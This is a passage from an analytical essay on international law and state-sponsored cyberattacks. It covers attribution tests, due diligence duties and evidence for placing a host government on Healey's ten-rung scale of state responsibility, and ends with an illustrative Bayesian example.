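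The judges held that "overall control" was enough for an organised military group. The state had to do more than finance and equip the group; it had to help plan and supervise its military operations, but did not have to direct each one. The judges reasoned that members of such a group normally obey its leaders, so a state that controls the group as a whole can be held responsible for what the members do. They kept a stricter test for individuals and for groups without that organisation. The United States might well have met the looser test for the contras, since it helped plan their campaign.

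In the *Bosnian Genocide* case (2007), brought by Bosnia against Serbia, the ICJ considered whether Serbia was responsible for the killings at Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than seven thousand Muslim men and boys from the town in July 1995. The court found that Belgrade had given these forces very important support. But the Bosnian Serb leaders had differed with Belgrade over strategy and kept some real independence, so their army was not a de facto organ of the state. Members of the army's main staff had decided to kill without Belgrade's instructions or effective control. The genocide was therefore not Serbia's own act, although Serbia had breached a separate duty to try to prevent it.

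The judges accepted that overall control might be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international. They rejected it as a test of state responsibility because it would make states answer for conduct too far removed from that of their own organs. They also required effective control over each operation in which violations occurred, rather than over the group's activity in general.

The International Law Commission had already noted in 2001 that the tribunal's task was to judge individuals and that its question concerned the rules of war. This is a good reason to give the tribunal less weight, but the two courts still gave different answers to the same question. The Appeals Chamber expressly described its test as the one for attributing private acts to states, and it criticised the ICJ's 1986 approach. Most later case law and scholarship have followed the ICJ.

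### The separatists in eastern Ukraine

A claimant can avoid the operation-by-operation test if it proves that the group depended completely on the state. The contras and the Bosnian Serbs had not met that standard, but in July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights found in *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* that the armed separatists of Donetsk and Luhansk did. The case covered events from 2014 to 2022, including the downing of flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine.

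The judges relied on several kinds of evidence:

- The separatists had received Russian orders and instructions on a range of strategic issues.
- Russia had supplied weapons on a significant scale from the earliest days, including the missile launcher that destroyed the airliner.
- In the summer of 2014, when the separatists were losing ground and asked for help, Russia sent them artillery, and Russian troops also gave them direct artillery support.
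- The strategy and tactics behind all the separatists' armed hostilities were, in the judges' view, "wholly devised" by Russia.

The European Court of Human Rights concluded that the separatists had been completely dependent on Russian military, political and economic support and were "a mere instrument" of Russia. This made them de facto organs of Russia under Article 4 from 11 May 2014. Russia later formally integrated them into its armed forces, which made them organs in the ordinary sense. The judges saw no need to date this change, since the separatists' conduct was attributable to Russia both before and after it. The Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights* describes the ruling against Russia as unanimous.

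The court based attribution on Article 4 and did not apply Article 8. It used the term "effective control" to mean control over territory, which helps determine whether the people there come under the protection of the European Convention on Human Rights. Khachatryan (2025) stresses in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* that the court kept that issue separate from attribution.

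The choice of article has a large practical effect. Once the separatists counted as organs, all their acts and omissions were attributable to Russia, and Ukraine did not need to show that Moscow had ordered each shelling or detention. Khachatryan notes that it made no difference whether a Russian officer or a separatist had launched the missile at MH17.

The judgment is best read as a case in which the strict test was met. The European Court of Human Rights used almost the same formula as the ICJ in 1986, based on the group's dependence and the state's control. The facts it found also differed from those in the Bosnian case, where the local leaders had their own strategy. However, Russia took no part in this stage of the proceedings and did not explain its military decisions, so nobody argued the opposite case on the merits. A group that asks for artillery has at least some will of its own,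 and Russian counsel might have relied on that.

The court added that any other solution would let states avoid their obligations by acting through bodies whose independence is "purely fictitious". That concern applies equally to hackers, but the holding will rarely cover them. For example, a ransomware gang that funds itself through ransoms and chooses its own victims is not completely dependent on any state.

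### Adoption after the event

Under Article 11, private conduct becomes the state's own if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it. The standard example is *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), in which Khomeini's decree made the continuing occupation of the US embassy in Tehran an act of Iran.

The International Law Commission says that verbal approval is generally not enough to make private conduct attributable to the state. Governments often applaud such conduct without accepting responsibility for it, and adoption requires them to treat it clearly and unequivocally as their own. The ICJ had used words such as "approval" and "endorsement", which fitted a case where the state had also decided to prolong the crime.

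When a state adopts private conduct without qualification, the Commission sees good reason to treat the state as responsible from the start of that conduct. It cites an arbitration over lighthouses in the former Ottoman Empire. Crete had begun to breach a concession agreement while it was still an autonomous Ottoman territory. Greece later endorsed the breach and continued it after acquiring the island, and the tribunal held Greece liable. In the Tehran case, backdating would have made no difference, because Iran was already responsible for failing to protect the embassy.

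Adoption can also matter when it is unclear whether a state directed private conduct. When a group of Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Buenos Aires in 1960 and took him to Israel, Argentina accused the Israeli government of complicity. Golda Meir, the foreign minister, neither admitted nor denied it and spoke of a "volunteer group". The captors may have been acting on Israeli instructions, but the Commission observes that where this is in doubt, a state's later adoption of the conduct can settle whether it counts as the state's own.

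States seldom openly adopt the operations of cyber proxies as their own, since a government that uses proxies usually wants to be able to deny it. Schmitt and Watts think the most likely case of adoption is a government that publicly approves of a hacking campaign and then supplies the means to continue it. Chen and colleagues also mention a suggestion that a state may adopt an operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect it from efforts to stop it.

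### Where Healey's ten rungs fall

Healey's rungs are not legal categories. The matches below follow from comparing his definitions with the articles.

| Rung | Article most likely to apply | Is the attack the state's own act? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 State-prohibited | None | No |
| 2 State-prohibited-but-inadequate | None | No |
| 3 State-ignored | None | No, though the inaction may breach a separate duty |
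| 4 State-encouraged | 11, if the state adopts the attack | Usually not |
| 5 State-shaped | 8 | Usually not, though the support may itself be unlawful |
| 6 State-coordinated | 8 | Disputed |
| 7 State-ordered | 8 (instructions) | Yes, for what the state ordered |
| 8 State-rogue-conducted | 4 and 7 | Yes, if the unit acted in an official capacity |
| 9 State-executed | 4 | Yes |
| 10 State-integrated | 4 for the state's forces; usually 8 for the private members | Yes, for operations under the common command |

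Encouraged and shaped operations usually do not count as the state's own. Chen and colleagues list political sympathy, encouragement, harbouring or tolerating hackers, and providing funds or tools as insufficient under Article 8. Lending a tool or offering a friendly hint would put a government on rung 5. The United States gave the contras far more than that, and their abuses still did not legally count as American acts.

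Rung 6 is disputed for two reasons. The first is disagreement over which test of control applies. A government that "suggests" targets and timing does no more than the United States did when it helped to select targets for the contras, so the attack normally remains private under the effective control test. Under the overall control test, the government would probably be responsible if it also finances or equips an organised group and takes part in its planning.

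The other reason is the word "direction" in Article 8. Schmitt and Watts treat direction and control as a single standard. Chen and colleagues report a different reading, in which a state directs a group by leading it over time and guiding its conduct, without giving express instructions. On that reading, an intelligence officer who meets a gang every month and steers it from one target to the next might qualify, but one who only once mentioned a poorly defended ministry would not.

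For an ordered attack, the instructions need not be detailed, but the attack must be traceable to them. An attack by a rogue unit is often easier to attribute to the state. Once investigators have shown that a military unit carried out the attack in its official role, they don't need to find an order, and the state is responsible even if it proves that its generals had forbidden the attack. In this one respect, Healey's decision to put rung 8 (rogue units) above rung 7 (ordered attacks) makes sense, because the state's legal responsibility is harder to escape on rung 8.

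### Whether to lower the bar for cyber proxies

The clearest objection to effective control is that states can plan around it. They can give hackers money, tools and a general idea of what would be welcome, and benefit from the result, without controlling any particular operation. The rule also rewards carelessness, because a government that supervises its hackers closely, as Maurer recommends, is legally responsible for what they do, while one that arms them and leaves them unsupervised usually is not.

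Some scholars therefore favour overall control for cyber operations, where a state's involvement is often indirect and easy to deny. The *Texas Law Review* essay *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* argues that "unclear and unrealistic attribution requirements" help create grey zones that encourage intrusions, but its main example does not support changing the control test. American agencies concluded that Russian military intelligence had passed emails stolen from the Democratic National Committee to WikiLeaks in 2016. Military intelligence is a state organ, so Article 4 applies and nobody has to prove control over a proxy. A looser rule on proxies would also not have removed the obstacles that slowed the American response. According to the essay, the agencies needed time to reach a confident judgement, and the White House feared escalation, wanted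 Russian cooperation over Syria and did not want to seem partisan before an election.

The opposing argument, which prevailed in 2007, is that a state should answer only for what it has done through its organs or through people it controls. An overall control test would make a government responsible for an attack that it neither chose nor knew about, because it had supported and helped to plan the group's other work. The victim state could then take countermeasures against that government. In cyberspace, where it is easy to mistake who belongs to which group, a looser test would add to the risk of punishing the wrong state. Chen and colleagues cite the governments of Brazil, Ireland, the Netherlands and Norway as supporting effective control for cyber operations.

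In a joint Chinese and European report published in December 2025, Chen and colleagues take a position between these camps. They accept that overall control may suit cyber operations better, and that states could make it a special rule for such operations through general practice if they also came to regard that practice as legally required. But they call it "premature" to describe this as current law. Chen and colleagues also doubt that the change would achieve what its supporters hope. The Yugoslav tribunal devised overall control for organised armed groups, while many hacker collectives have no settled membership or chain of command. Their ties to a government may consist of shared beliefs and aims, with no hierarchy for a court to examine.

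That last objection is the strongest, since it holds even for those who find effective control too strict. A looser test would mainly cover governments on rung 6, and some on rung 5, that work with disciplined groups, but it would not reach rungs 3 and 4. If Canfil is right that governments give private hackers no more help than a job requires, some governments would respond to the new rule by ending that help while still tolerating the hackers.

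## The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A government on rung 3 or 4 has neither ordered nor controlled the attack, so the attribution rules seldom make it responsible for the attack. It can still breach international law by failing in its duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to other states from its territory.

The duty is older than the internet. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, cites a 1941 award between the United States and Canada over smoke from a Canadian smelter. The arbitrators wrote that no state has the right to permit such use of its territory when the consequences are serious. A claim of this kind has four elements:

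- **Harm or risk.** The activity affects another state's rights and threatens or causes serious harm. Lawyers have not settled how serious it must be.
- **Knowledge.** The host government knows about the activity (actual knowledge) or should know about it (constructive knowledge).
- **Capacity.** The government has some means of stopping or reducing the harm.
- **Reasonable measures.** The government fails to take the steps that its knowledge and capacity make reasonable.

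This is one of the duties of effort that Varga describes. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a handbook on cyber operations written by an international group of legal experts, accordingly requires a state to take all feasible measures to end an operation with serious consequences abroad.

### What Albania knew

On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters near the Greek island of Corfu, and more than forty sailors died. In *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), before the International Court of Justice, Britain argued that Albania had laid the mines, or that Yugoslav ships had laid them with Albania's connivance. Failing that, it argued that nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge.

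In the Corfu Channel case, Britain offered no evidence that Albania had laid the mines itself, and Albania said it had no navy. To support its other claim, that Yugoslavia had laid them, Britain called a former Yugoslav officer who said he had seen crews load mines onto two minesweepers. The judges said so grave a charge needed more certainty. They never established who laid the mines, but they held Albania responsible because it must have known about them. The case supports Healey's claim that officials can sometimes assign blame without knowing who carried out an attack.

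Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove this knowledge or shift the burden of proof. But the judges said a host state may have to explain what it did to find out, and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing. They also allowed the victim state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, because it cannot investigate inside another state's borders, but the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

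Some of the evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Its forces had watched the strait closely and fired towards British cruisers in May 1946. Shortly before the explosions, an acting coastal commander received orders to have lookouts report every movement in the channel. After British ships swept the minefield in November, Albania protested to the United Nations about the sweeping but not about the mines. Greece appointed a commission to investigate the explosions, but Albania did not investigate them.

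The remaining evidence concerned what the lookouts could have seen. The court's experts estimated that the minelayers had spent two to two and a half hours in the area, passing within about 500 metres of the coast. To test visibility, they had a small, blacked-out motor ship sail past a lookout post on a moonless night. Observers heard its engine at 1,800 metres and sighted it at 570 metres. The experts concluded that lookouts keeping a normal watch must have noticed the minelaying.

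*Corfu Channel Case*, a note on the judgment, records that the Soviet judge, Krylov, dissented on this point because he thought probabilities were not enough to condemn a state. The visibility test does leave a gap in the evidence, because it shows what alert lookouts would have seen rather than what the lookouts on duty that night saw. Albania's later conduct helps to fill that gap, since a government that had just learned of a secret minefield in its waters would normally complain about whoever laid it.

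Once Albania knew about the mines, it had to warn shipping. The judges accepted that a general warning might have been impossible if the minelayers had come only the night before. But a lookout reported the approaching British ships at about 13:00, almost two hours before the first explosion, and the authorities made no attempt to warn them.

The International Court of Justice inferred that Albania actually knew. Constructive knowledge also covers a government that did not know but should have. The Tallinn experts accept constructive knowledge for cyber operations, but they reject a general duty to monitor networks. A government is therefore not at fault merely because its police failed to discover a rented server that nobody had mentioned. A victim can settle much of the argument about knowledge by sending the host government the server's address and evidence of the attack. Healey's imagined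 call between presidents would serve the same legal purpose.

### Influence over people outside the territory

The Genocide Convention required Serbia to try to prevent the killings at Srebrenica, and the *Bosnian Genocide* judgment held it responsible for failing to do so. This part of the judgment shows how a court can assess a state's capacity to prevent harm.

The judges measured Serbia's capacity by its ability to influence the people likely to commit genocide. They considered geographical distance and the strength of political and other links. Serbia's political, military and financial ties gave it more influence over the Bosnian Serbs than any other state had. Serbia also knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide once Bosnian Serb forces had decided to take the Srebrenica area. Yet it could not show that it had taken any initiative to prevent the killings.

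Serbia could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its efforts to prevent the genocide would have failed. It had a duty to use the means reasonably available to it, and several states acting together might succeed where one would not. But the judges ordered no financial compensation for the failure to prevent the genocide, because they could not say with enough confidence that Serbian efforts would have averted it.

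The ruling applies less directly to ordinary cross-border attacks. Serbia's duty came from a treaty about an exceptionally serious crime, and the judges said they were not setting a rule for every treaty that requires prevention. The killings also took place outside Serbia. Still, the reasoning about influence is useful where a host government's police are weak but its intelligence officers are on good terms with a gang. Such a government may be able to get an attack called off even if it cannot arrest anyone.

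### Was Zaire unable or unwilling?

The closest judicial test of that distinction is the International Court of Justice's *Activités armées (arrêt)* (2005), usually known in English as *Armed Activities*. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (Zaire until May 1997) had sued Uganda for invading it. Uganda counter-claimed that successive governments in Kinshasa had supported or tolerated rebels who attacked Uganda from Congolese territory.

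The judges rejected Uganda's claim that Zaire actively supported anti-Ugandan groups from 1994 to 1997, when Mobutu was in power. Most of Uganda's evidence consisted of uncorroborated reports from its own military intelligence, many of them unsigned. The claim of toleration differed because the Congo admitted that anti-Ugandan groups had operated on its territory since at least 1986. The judges also treated the ban on tolerating such groups as customary law.

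Uganda's own description of the border region helped to defeat its claim. Uganda had told the court that the rebels operated freely there because the land was mountainous and more than 1,500 kilometres from Kinshasa. It added that central and regional officials had been almost completely absent throughout Mobutu's 32 years in power. Rebels hostile to Zaire also used the region, and neither government could stop either set of rebels. The judges could not conclude from this evidence that Zaire's inaction amounted to toleration.

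The facts were more favourable to the Congo from May 1997 to August 1998, when its new government let Ugandan troops deploy in the border region, took joint action with them against the rebels and signed a border security agreement. Even together, the two armies could not end the attacks, and the judges rejected this part of the claim too.

In *Declaration of Judge Tomka* (2005), Tomka agreed about the second period but not the first. He argued that neither difficult terrain nor the absence of officials makes a state's duty less strict. In his view, when harm comes from a state's territory, the state is presumed to have breached its duty unless it shows that it made good efforts. The Congo had given the court no credible information about any such effort by Zaire. Tomka also worried that, if an empty province excused the host state, its neighbour might claim a right to enter and stop the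 attacks itself.

The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005) records that fourteen judges voted to reject the counter-claim and three to uphold it. Judge Kooijmans, one of the three, thought that the Congo should have produced evidence of its vigilance. Judge Parra-Aranguren voted with the majority but found it inconsistent that the court counted geography in the Congo's favour yet rarely considered it when judging Uganda's efforts to keep order in Ituri, a Congolese district that Uganda occupied. Kateka, the judge Uganda had appointed, complained more broadly in *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka* that the court had treated the two sides unevenly.

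The strongest evidence for the majority's view is that Zaire also failed to stop its own enemies in the region. Mobutu had good reason to defeat rebels who threatened his government, so his failure suggests that Zaire was too weak to defeat them.

Tomka has the better argument on effort. The International Court of Justice reached the same result for a government that had made no visible effort as for one that had sent troops. But the general presumption of breach that Tomka proposed would be hard to reconcile with *Corfu Channel*, in which the judges held that territorial control alone does not shift the burden of proof. A narrower rule would avoid that difficulty. A government that admits it knew about the attackers should have to describe what it tried, since it, unlike the victim, has the records. Byman would go further and ask whether Mobutu had chosen to leave the region ungoverned for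 three decades. The majority did not treat that history as a fault.

### Duties to investigate and regulate

In *Ukraine v. Russia* (January 2024), the ICJ applied a more specific duty under the 1999 treaty against terrorist financing. Ukraine had sent Russia information about people it suspected of raising money for armed groups in eastern Ukraine. The judges held that Russia had breached the treaty by failing to investigate the alleged facts.

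The duty to investigate had a fairly low threshold. A state could disregard wholly unsubstantiated allegations, but the information did not have to prove an offence, because finding that out is the purpose of an investigation. The duty to freeze money required more. A state needed reasonable grounds to suspect that the money was meant for terrorism, and Ukraine had not supplied them. The judges rejected Ukraine's other claims under this treaty. They also interpreted "funds" to mean resources with financial value, so supplying weapons did not count as financing.

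The judgment offers a sensible way to match what a state must do to the strength of the evidence. A credible report should prompt an inquiry, and interfering with someone's property requires stronger evidence. The victim of a cyberattack could ask a host government to preserve a server's records on less evidence than it would need to have the server seized. But the court was interpreting one treaty, and its ruling does not create a general duty to investigate hackers.

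The court's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change concerns what a government must do before any particular complaint arises. The judges said that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit greenhouse gas emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The wrongful conduct is the government's own failure to regulate, so a company's emissions don't have to be attributed to the state. The judges treated due diligence as a demanding standard that takes account of states' different capabilities.

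This matters for the government at rung 2 that cannot seize a server because its parliament has never passed the necessary law. If due diligence includes having adequate laws, a government with time and notice cannot use the missing law as an excuse forever. However, an advisory opinion does not bind states, and this one drew on climate treaties and well-developed environmental law. Applying it to hackers, or to companies that train AI models, would require arguing by analogy.

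### The dispute over cyberspace

In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" using information and communications technologies. The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

The norm is also limited to internationally wrongful acts, which only states and other subjects of international law can commit. Read literally, it therefore excludes attacks by a gang working for itself. The duty in *Corfu Channel* covers "acts contrary to the rights of other States", which can include private attacks. Under another 2015 norm, states should respond to appropriate requests for help against malicious activity that targets critical infrastructure from their territory, which partly fills the gap.

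In 2021 a later UN group said that under the norm on territory, a government that learns of an attack, whether from its own agencies or from a foreign notification, should take reasonably available and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address it. The group did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks, and it said that a government without the capacity to respond could ask other states or private companies for help.

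Governments disagree about whether the norm reflects a binding duty. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Estonia and Japan say that due diligence is a legal obligation that applies to cyber operations. In 2024 the African Union and the European Union took similar positions. The United Kingdom, Israel and New Zealand have said they are not persuaded that a binding rule specific to cyberspace exists yet.

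Supporters of a binding duty argue that the general rule against knowingly letting others use a state's territory to violate foreign states' rights should also cover the servers on that territory. Sceptics reply that customary law requires consistent practice by states that believe they are legally bound, and they see states' choice of a voluntary norm as a sign that this belief is missing. *A Cyber Duty of Due Diligence*, written soon after the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* appeared in 2017, argues that a victim could not yet point to consistent practice or settled legal belief to show that a host state breached the law by failing to monitor or regulate its networks.

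The argument that some duty exists is now stronger than the argument against it, because the 1949 Corfu Channel formula is not limited to mines or the sea, and many more governments have endorsed the duty since 2017. The sceptics' doubts about its content are reasonable, since governments that accept the duty have not agreed on how much harm triggers it, when they should have known of an attack, or how quickly they must act. A victim therefore has a much better claim against a government that ignored detailed warnings than against one that bought too little monitoring equipment.

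### Surveillance and pretexts for retaliation

A strict duty could also encourage harmful surveillance. A government required to prevent every attack from its territory would have a reason to inspect all the traffic on its networks, including private messages. A government that already wanted to watch its critics could describe the surveillance as an international obligation.

The essay is mainly about retaliation. In its hypothetical, State B incites violence in State A through servers in State C. State A cannot prove who is behind the campaign, so it cannot take countermeasures against State B. But if State C ignores a warning about its servers, that failure is a separate wrong, and State A may take countermeasures against State C. State A can then respond lawfully without tracing the campaign to its source, but State B faces no countermeasures and can move to servers in another careless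 country.

A more demanding duty would put more states in breach, especially poorer ones that cannot monitor their networks. Each breach would give other states another possible ground for countermeasures, and states might begin exchanging countermeasures. The essay also warns that officials who get used to breaking rules as a permitted response might come to treat it as an ordinary policy option.

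The usual reply is that the duty's limits already deal with much of this. The Tallinn experts limit the duty to cases where the state has knowledge and the harm is serious, and they require only feasible measures. A duty to act on a specific warning doesn't require a government to read everyone's messages, and the government must still respect privacy and free expression. A poor country that examines the warning and asks for help has a good defence. The essay also acknowledges that a victim must demand that the host state stop its breach before taking countermeasures, must keep them proportionate, and bears the legal risk if its evidence is wrong.

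This reply works against the strictest versions of the duty, such as one requiring constant monitoring, because the limits exclude them. It works less well against pretexts, because courts do not usually review countermeasures before a state takes them. A powerful victim state can therefore decide for itself that its warning was adequate and the host's answer was not. Written notice with enough technical detail for the host to check would at least let other governments judge whether the complaint was genuine.

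### What the elements say about rungs 1 to 5

The elements of the duty separate the lowest levels of Healey's scale more clearly than his definitions do. The table assumes that the duty applies to the attack and that the attack seriously harms another state.

| The host government | Knows? | Able to act? | Makes a reasonable effort? | Breach of the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has not noticed the attack (no rung) | No | Perhaps | No | Only if it should have known |
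| Rung 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rung 2, trying but too weak | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Rung 2, lacking only the political will | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rung 3, capable but inactive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak and inactive, as in Zaire before May 1997 | Yes | Barely | None shown | No for the majority, yes for Tomka |

Capacity still separates rung 1 from rung 2, but rungs 2 and 3 now differ in effort, which outsiders can check more easily than willingness. The last row remains difficult because a government that has never tried cannot easily show what it could have done. Asking for outside help is one of the few efforts open to almost any government, so a weak government that refuses a genuine offer of help loses much of its excuse.

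At rung 4, public encouragement is good evidence that the government knew about the attack. The government still has a duty to stop the attack while its ministers praise it, and their praise makes it harder to believe a later claim that the police tried their best.

At rung 5, a state's support can prove its capacity to restrain the attackers as well as its knowledge. An officer who lends hackers a tool can contact them and may be able to threaten to withdraw further help. The reasoning about Belgrade's influence suggests that the government should use such connections to restrain them. If it does not, it can be in breach of due diligence even if nobody can prove that it controlled the attack.

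The victim may still have difficulty getting compensation. *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, a note on the later reparations judgment against Uganda, explains that the ICJ awarded nothing for damage by rebel groups if Uganda neither controlled them nor breached a duty of vigilance over them. Where Uganda had unlawfully supported a group, it could owe reparations only for injuries with a sufficiently direct link to that support. Albania had to compensate Britain in 1949 because a warning could have kept the ships away from the mines. A hospital's government would need similar evidence that seizing the gang's servers in time would have prevented the damage, which is hard to produce if the gang had spare servers elsewhere.

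## Evidence that places a government on a rung

Legal attribution depends on whom a government instructed or controlled, and the duty to prevent harm depends on what it knew and could have done. Outsiders seldom see any of this directly, so analysts have to rely on indirect signs to place a government on a rung. *Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* notes that the most advanced states no longer find it difficult to identify the machines behind an intrusion, but that identifying the people, organisations or states legally responsible is still hard.

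Evidence helps to place a government only if it is more likely to appear on one rung than on the next. A foreign ministry's denial is almost useless, because governments on every rung issue denials. In *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a collection of essays by American and Chinese researchers, Levite treats attackers' claims of credit as no more reliable than denials.

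### What separates neighbouring rungs

The table below follows from Healey's definitions, except that governments lacking only the political will to act are on rung 3.

| Boundary | What points to the higher rung | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Police answer requests promptly, but the attack continues | The gang moved abroad faster than any police force could act |
| 2–3 | Police who know of the attack decline cheap steps that they take in domestic cases | A law bars them from sharing evidence with foreigners |
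| 3–4 | Ministers or state media praise the attackers | One politician is speaking for himself |
| 4–5 | Officials give the attackers money, tools or warnings | The attackers bought or stole the tools |
| 5–6 | Officials suggest targets, and several groups act on the suggestion | The groups all reacted to the same news |
| 6–7 | An official assigns a target, and payment or protection depends on obedience | A middleman invented the order to impress his hackers |
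| 7–8 | State personnel carried out the attack without their leaders' knowledge | Private contractors were using a government network |
| 8–9 | Leaders approved the attack, or let it continue after learning of it | Word has not yet reached them |
| 9–10 | Private hackers and state forces take targets from one commander | Both copied a list that somebody published online |

Near the bottom of the scale, arrests are stronger evidence when convictions follow, and convicting an organiser is stronger evidence than convicting a courier. Public praise is easy to observe, but it is evidence only of approval. Praise during an attack counts for more than praise afterwards, because the attackers can still act on it.

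It matters who pays whom. A gang that pays a police officer is probably buying protection, which fits rung 2 if his superiors would punish him and rung 3 if they knowingly let it continue. An intelligence officer who pays a gang is supporting it, which suggests at least rung 5, and a fee for hitting a particular target suggests rung 7. But a gang that the state supports can also pay the state, since Levite describes arrangements in which states divide the loot with their proxies.

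When suspects are warned before a raid, it is hard to place the government on a rung until investigators know who warned them. It may have been a ministry carrying out policy or a bribed constable acting against his government's wishes. How the government treats the official afterwards is often the best clue.

Shared tools and infrastructure are common evidence for the middle rungs. Chatham House reports that Google's threat analysts, Microsoft and Recorded Future classify possible proxies by this evidence and by the groups' targets, timing, public statements and responsiveness to a state's priorities. They avoid claiming that a state commands a group unless the evidence is overwhelming. This caution is sensible because unrelated groups may use similar tools, and state hackers sometimes disguise themselves by working through criminals' systems. Use of a server that only a military unit can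 log in to is much better evidence than use of a program anyone can buy.

Analysts should compare a group's targets with those that chance or profit would produce. Suppose a gang attacks 200 companies in a year, and six are defence contractors in countries that have quarrelled with the gang's host state. If 3 per cent of all companies with the same weak software are such contractors, a gang choosing among those companies at random would also hit about six, so that number alone is not evidence of a pattern.

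Timing is stronger evidence of state involvement when attackers move before an event becomes public. An attack on a ministry an hour after a diplomatic row could be the work of anyone who follows the news. A group that disables a border region's telephones an hour before an unannounced invasion probably had inside information, although that alone does not prove it was following orders.

An intercepted order is the best evidence for rung 7 if the message is genuine, the sender had authority, and the attackers received it before they acted. An order to stop can be just as informative. If a gang abandons a profitable attack because an officer tells it to, the officer has some control over the gang, even if he did not start the attack.

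On the highest rungs, the government's own people or its joint command are already involved, and investigators need to learn what the leadership knew. Levite asks whether an attack was a clear policy choice or the work of a mistaken, overzealous or corrupt state body. The leaders' later conduct helps answer this. If they promote the officers responsible, they probably approved of the attack, either beforehand or afterwards. The answer matters more to a diplomat choosing a response than to a lawyer establishing responsibility, because a rogue unit's official acts are attributable to the state anyway.

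### A request for help as a test

Asking the host government for help can produce new evidence, as in Healey's imagined call between presidents. But a general plea to stop an attack is a poor way to tell weak governments from unwilling ones, because both may fail to stop it. A better request includes steps that even a weak government could take. The expected responses are below, though real governments will not always fit them.

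| Request | Willing and able | Willing but weak | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records of a named server | Does so the same day | Does so late, or asks how | Replies after the records have gone |
| Accept free technical help | Accepts, or does the work itself | Accepts | Declines and does nothing |
| Open a joint investigation | Agrees, with conditions | Agrees, and leans on the visitors | Refuses, or offers only briefings |
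| Arrest a named organiser | Arrests and tries him | Searches for him and fails | Arrests a junior member, or nobody |

The first two requests are the most informative, because a lack of capacity hardly explains refusing them. Victims care most about the last request, but it is less useful for telling weak governments from unwilling ones, because the organiser remains free in both cases.

A government may have legitimate reasons to refuse a request, so investigators should offer alternatives. A government whose constitution forbids extraditing citizens can usually try a suspect at home, and one that fears foreign spies on its networks can copy the data itself. If it rejects every alternative, legal obstacles become a less convincing explanation for its refusal.

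Levite suggests that the type of regime should affect how outsiders interpret inaction. The more tightly a government polices and monitors its population, the more likely it is that state bodies at least acquiesce to hackers operating on its territory. Repeated failure to investigate despite warnings makes this much more likely still. The second part of this argument is stronger, because repeated inaction after specific warnings is harder to excuse. A security service that is good at finding dissidents may be bad at tracing rented servers, so its reach shows only that a government's claim of general weakness deserves scrutiny.

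A government can stage cooperation to get its benefits without its drawbacks. Police can raid a building that the gang left the night before, or arrest junior members in front of cameras and release them a month later. A prosecutor can open a case and never bring charges. The government can even make a real arrest when the person is no longer useful to it.

The victim state can guard against this by agreeing in advance what counts as success. It might ask whether the organisers are in prison a year later, whether police froze the money, and whether the same people are working again under another name. A fall in attacks is weaker evidence, since a gang may pause until attention fades.

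Repeating the test also makes staging harder. Scott Collard, a US naval officer writing in Levite and colleagues' collection, recommends a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea as a model. Under it, American and Soviet officials raised complaints about dangerous manoeuvres with each other through naval attachés and met every year to review them. Collard thinks such private channels help governments distinguish technical failures and human error from deliberate policy. A yearly review would also record which promises a host government had kept.

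The test can compromise an investigation, because a useful request contains server addresses, names and dates that an official who sympathises with the gang can pass on. Investigators may therefore begin with details they can risk losing and watch whether the gang reacts. If it abandons only the server named in the request, they have lost one lead but gained some evidence that the host's police leaked the request.

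### A worked example

Analysts can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities as evidence arrives, to combine such signs. They start with a prior for each explanation, its probability before the new evidence. They then multiply each prior by a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and rescale the results so they add up to 1.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real country. A victim state considers three explanations for an attack. The host government may be trying and failing to stop it (inadequate), it may be knowingly leaving it alone (ignored), or its conduct may fall on rungs 4 to 10 (encouraged or higher). The host first refuses a joint investigation, and later someone warns the suspects before a raid.

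| | Inadequate | Ignored | Encouraged or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Likelihood of a refusal | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after the refusal | 0.145 | 0.507 | 0.348 |
| Likelihood of a tip-off | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Probability after both | 0.035 | 0.371 | 0.594 |

For the refusal, the three products are 0.05, 0.175 and 0.12. Dividing each by their total, 0.345, gives the third row, which is then the prior for the tip-off.

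The evidence against honest weakness is much stronger than the evidence for encouragement over indifference. Multiplying the likelihoods of the two events gives 0.01 for an inadequate government, 0.15 for one that ignores the attack and 0.56 for one that encourages it or goes further. The events are 56 times as likely under encouragement as under weakness, but less than four times as likely as under indifference. Encouragement is the most probable explanation, with about a 40% chance that it is wrong.

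This calculation treats the refusal and the tip-off as independent once the government's rung is fixed, but they may not be. If one official handles foreign requests, takes the gang's money, and routinely refuses investigations and warns suspects, the tip-off adds no information once analysts know about the refusal. The probabilities should then stay at 0.145, 0.507 and 0.348. Treating the tip-off as separate evidence would count the same official's corruption twice, which is enough to move encouragement from second place to first.

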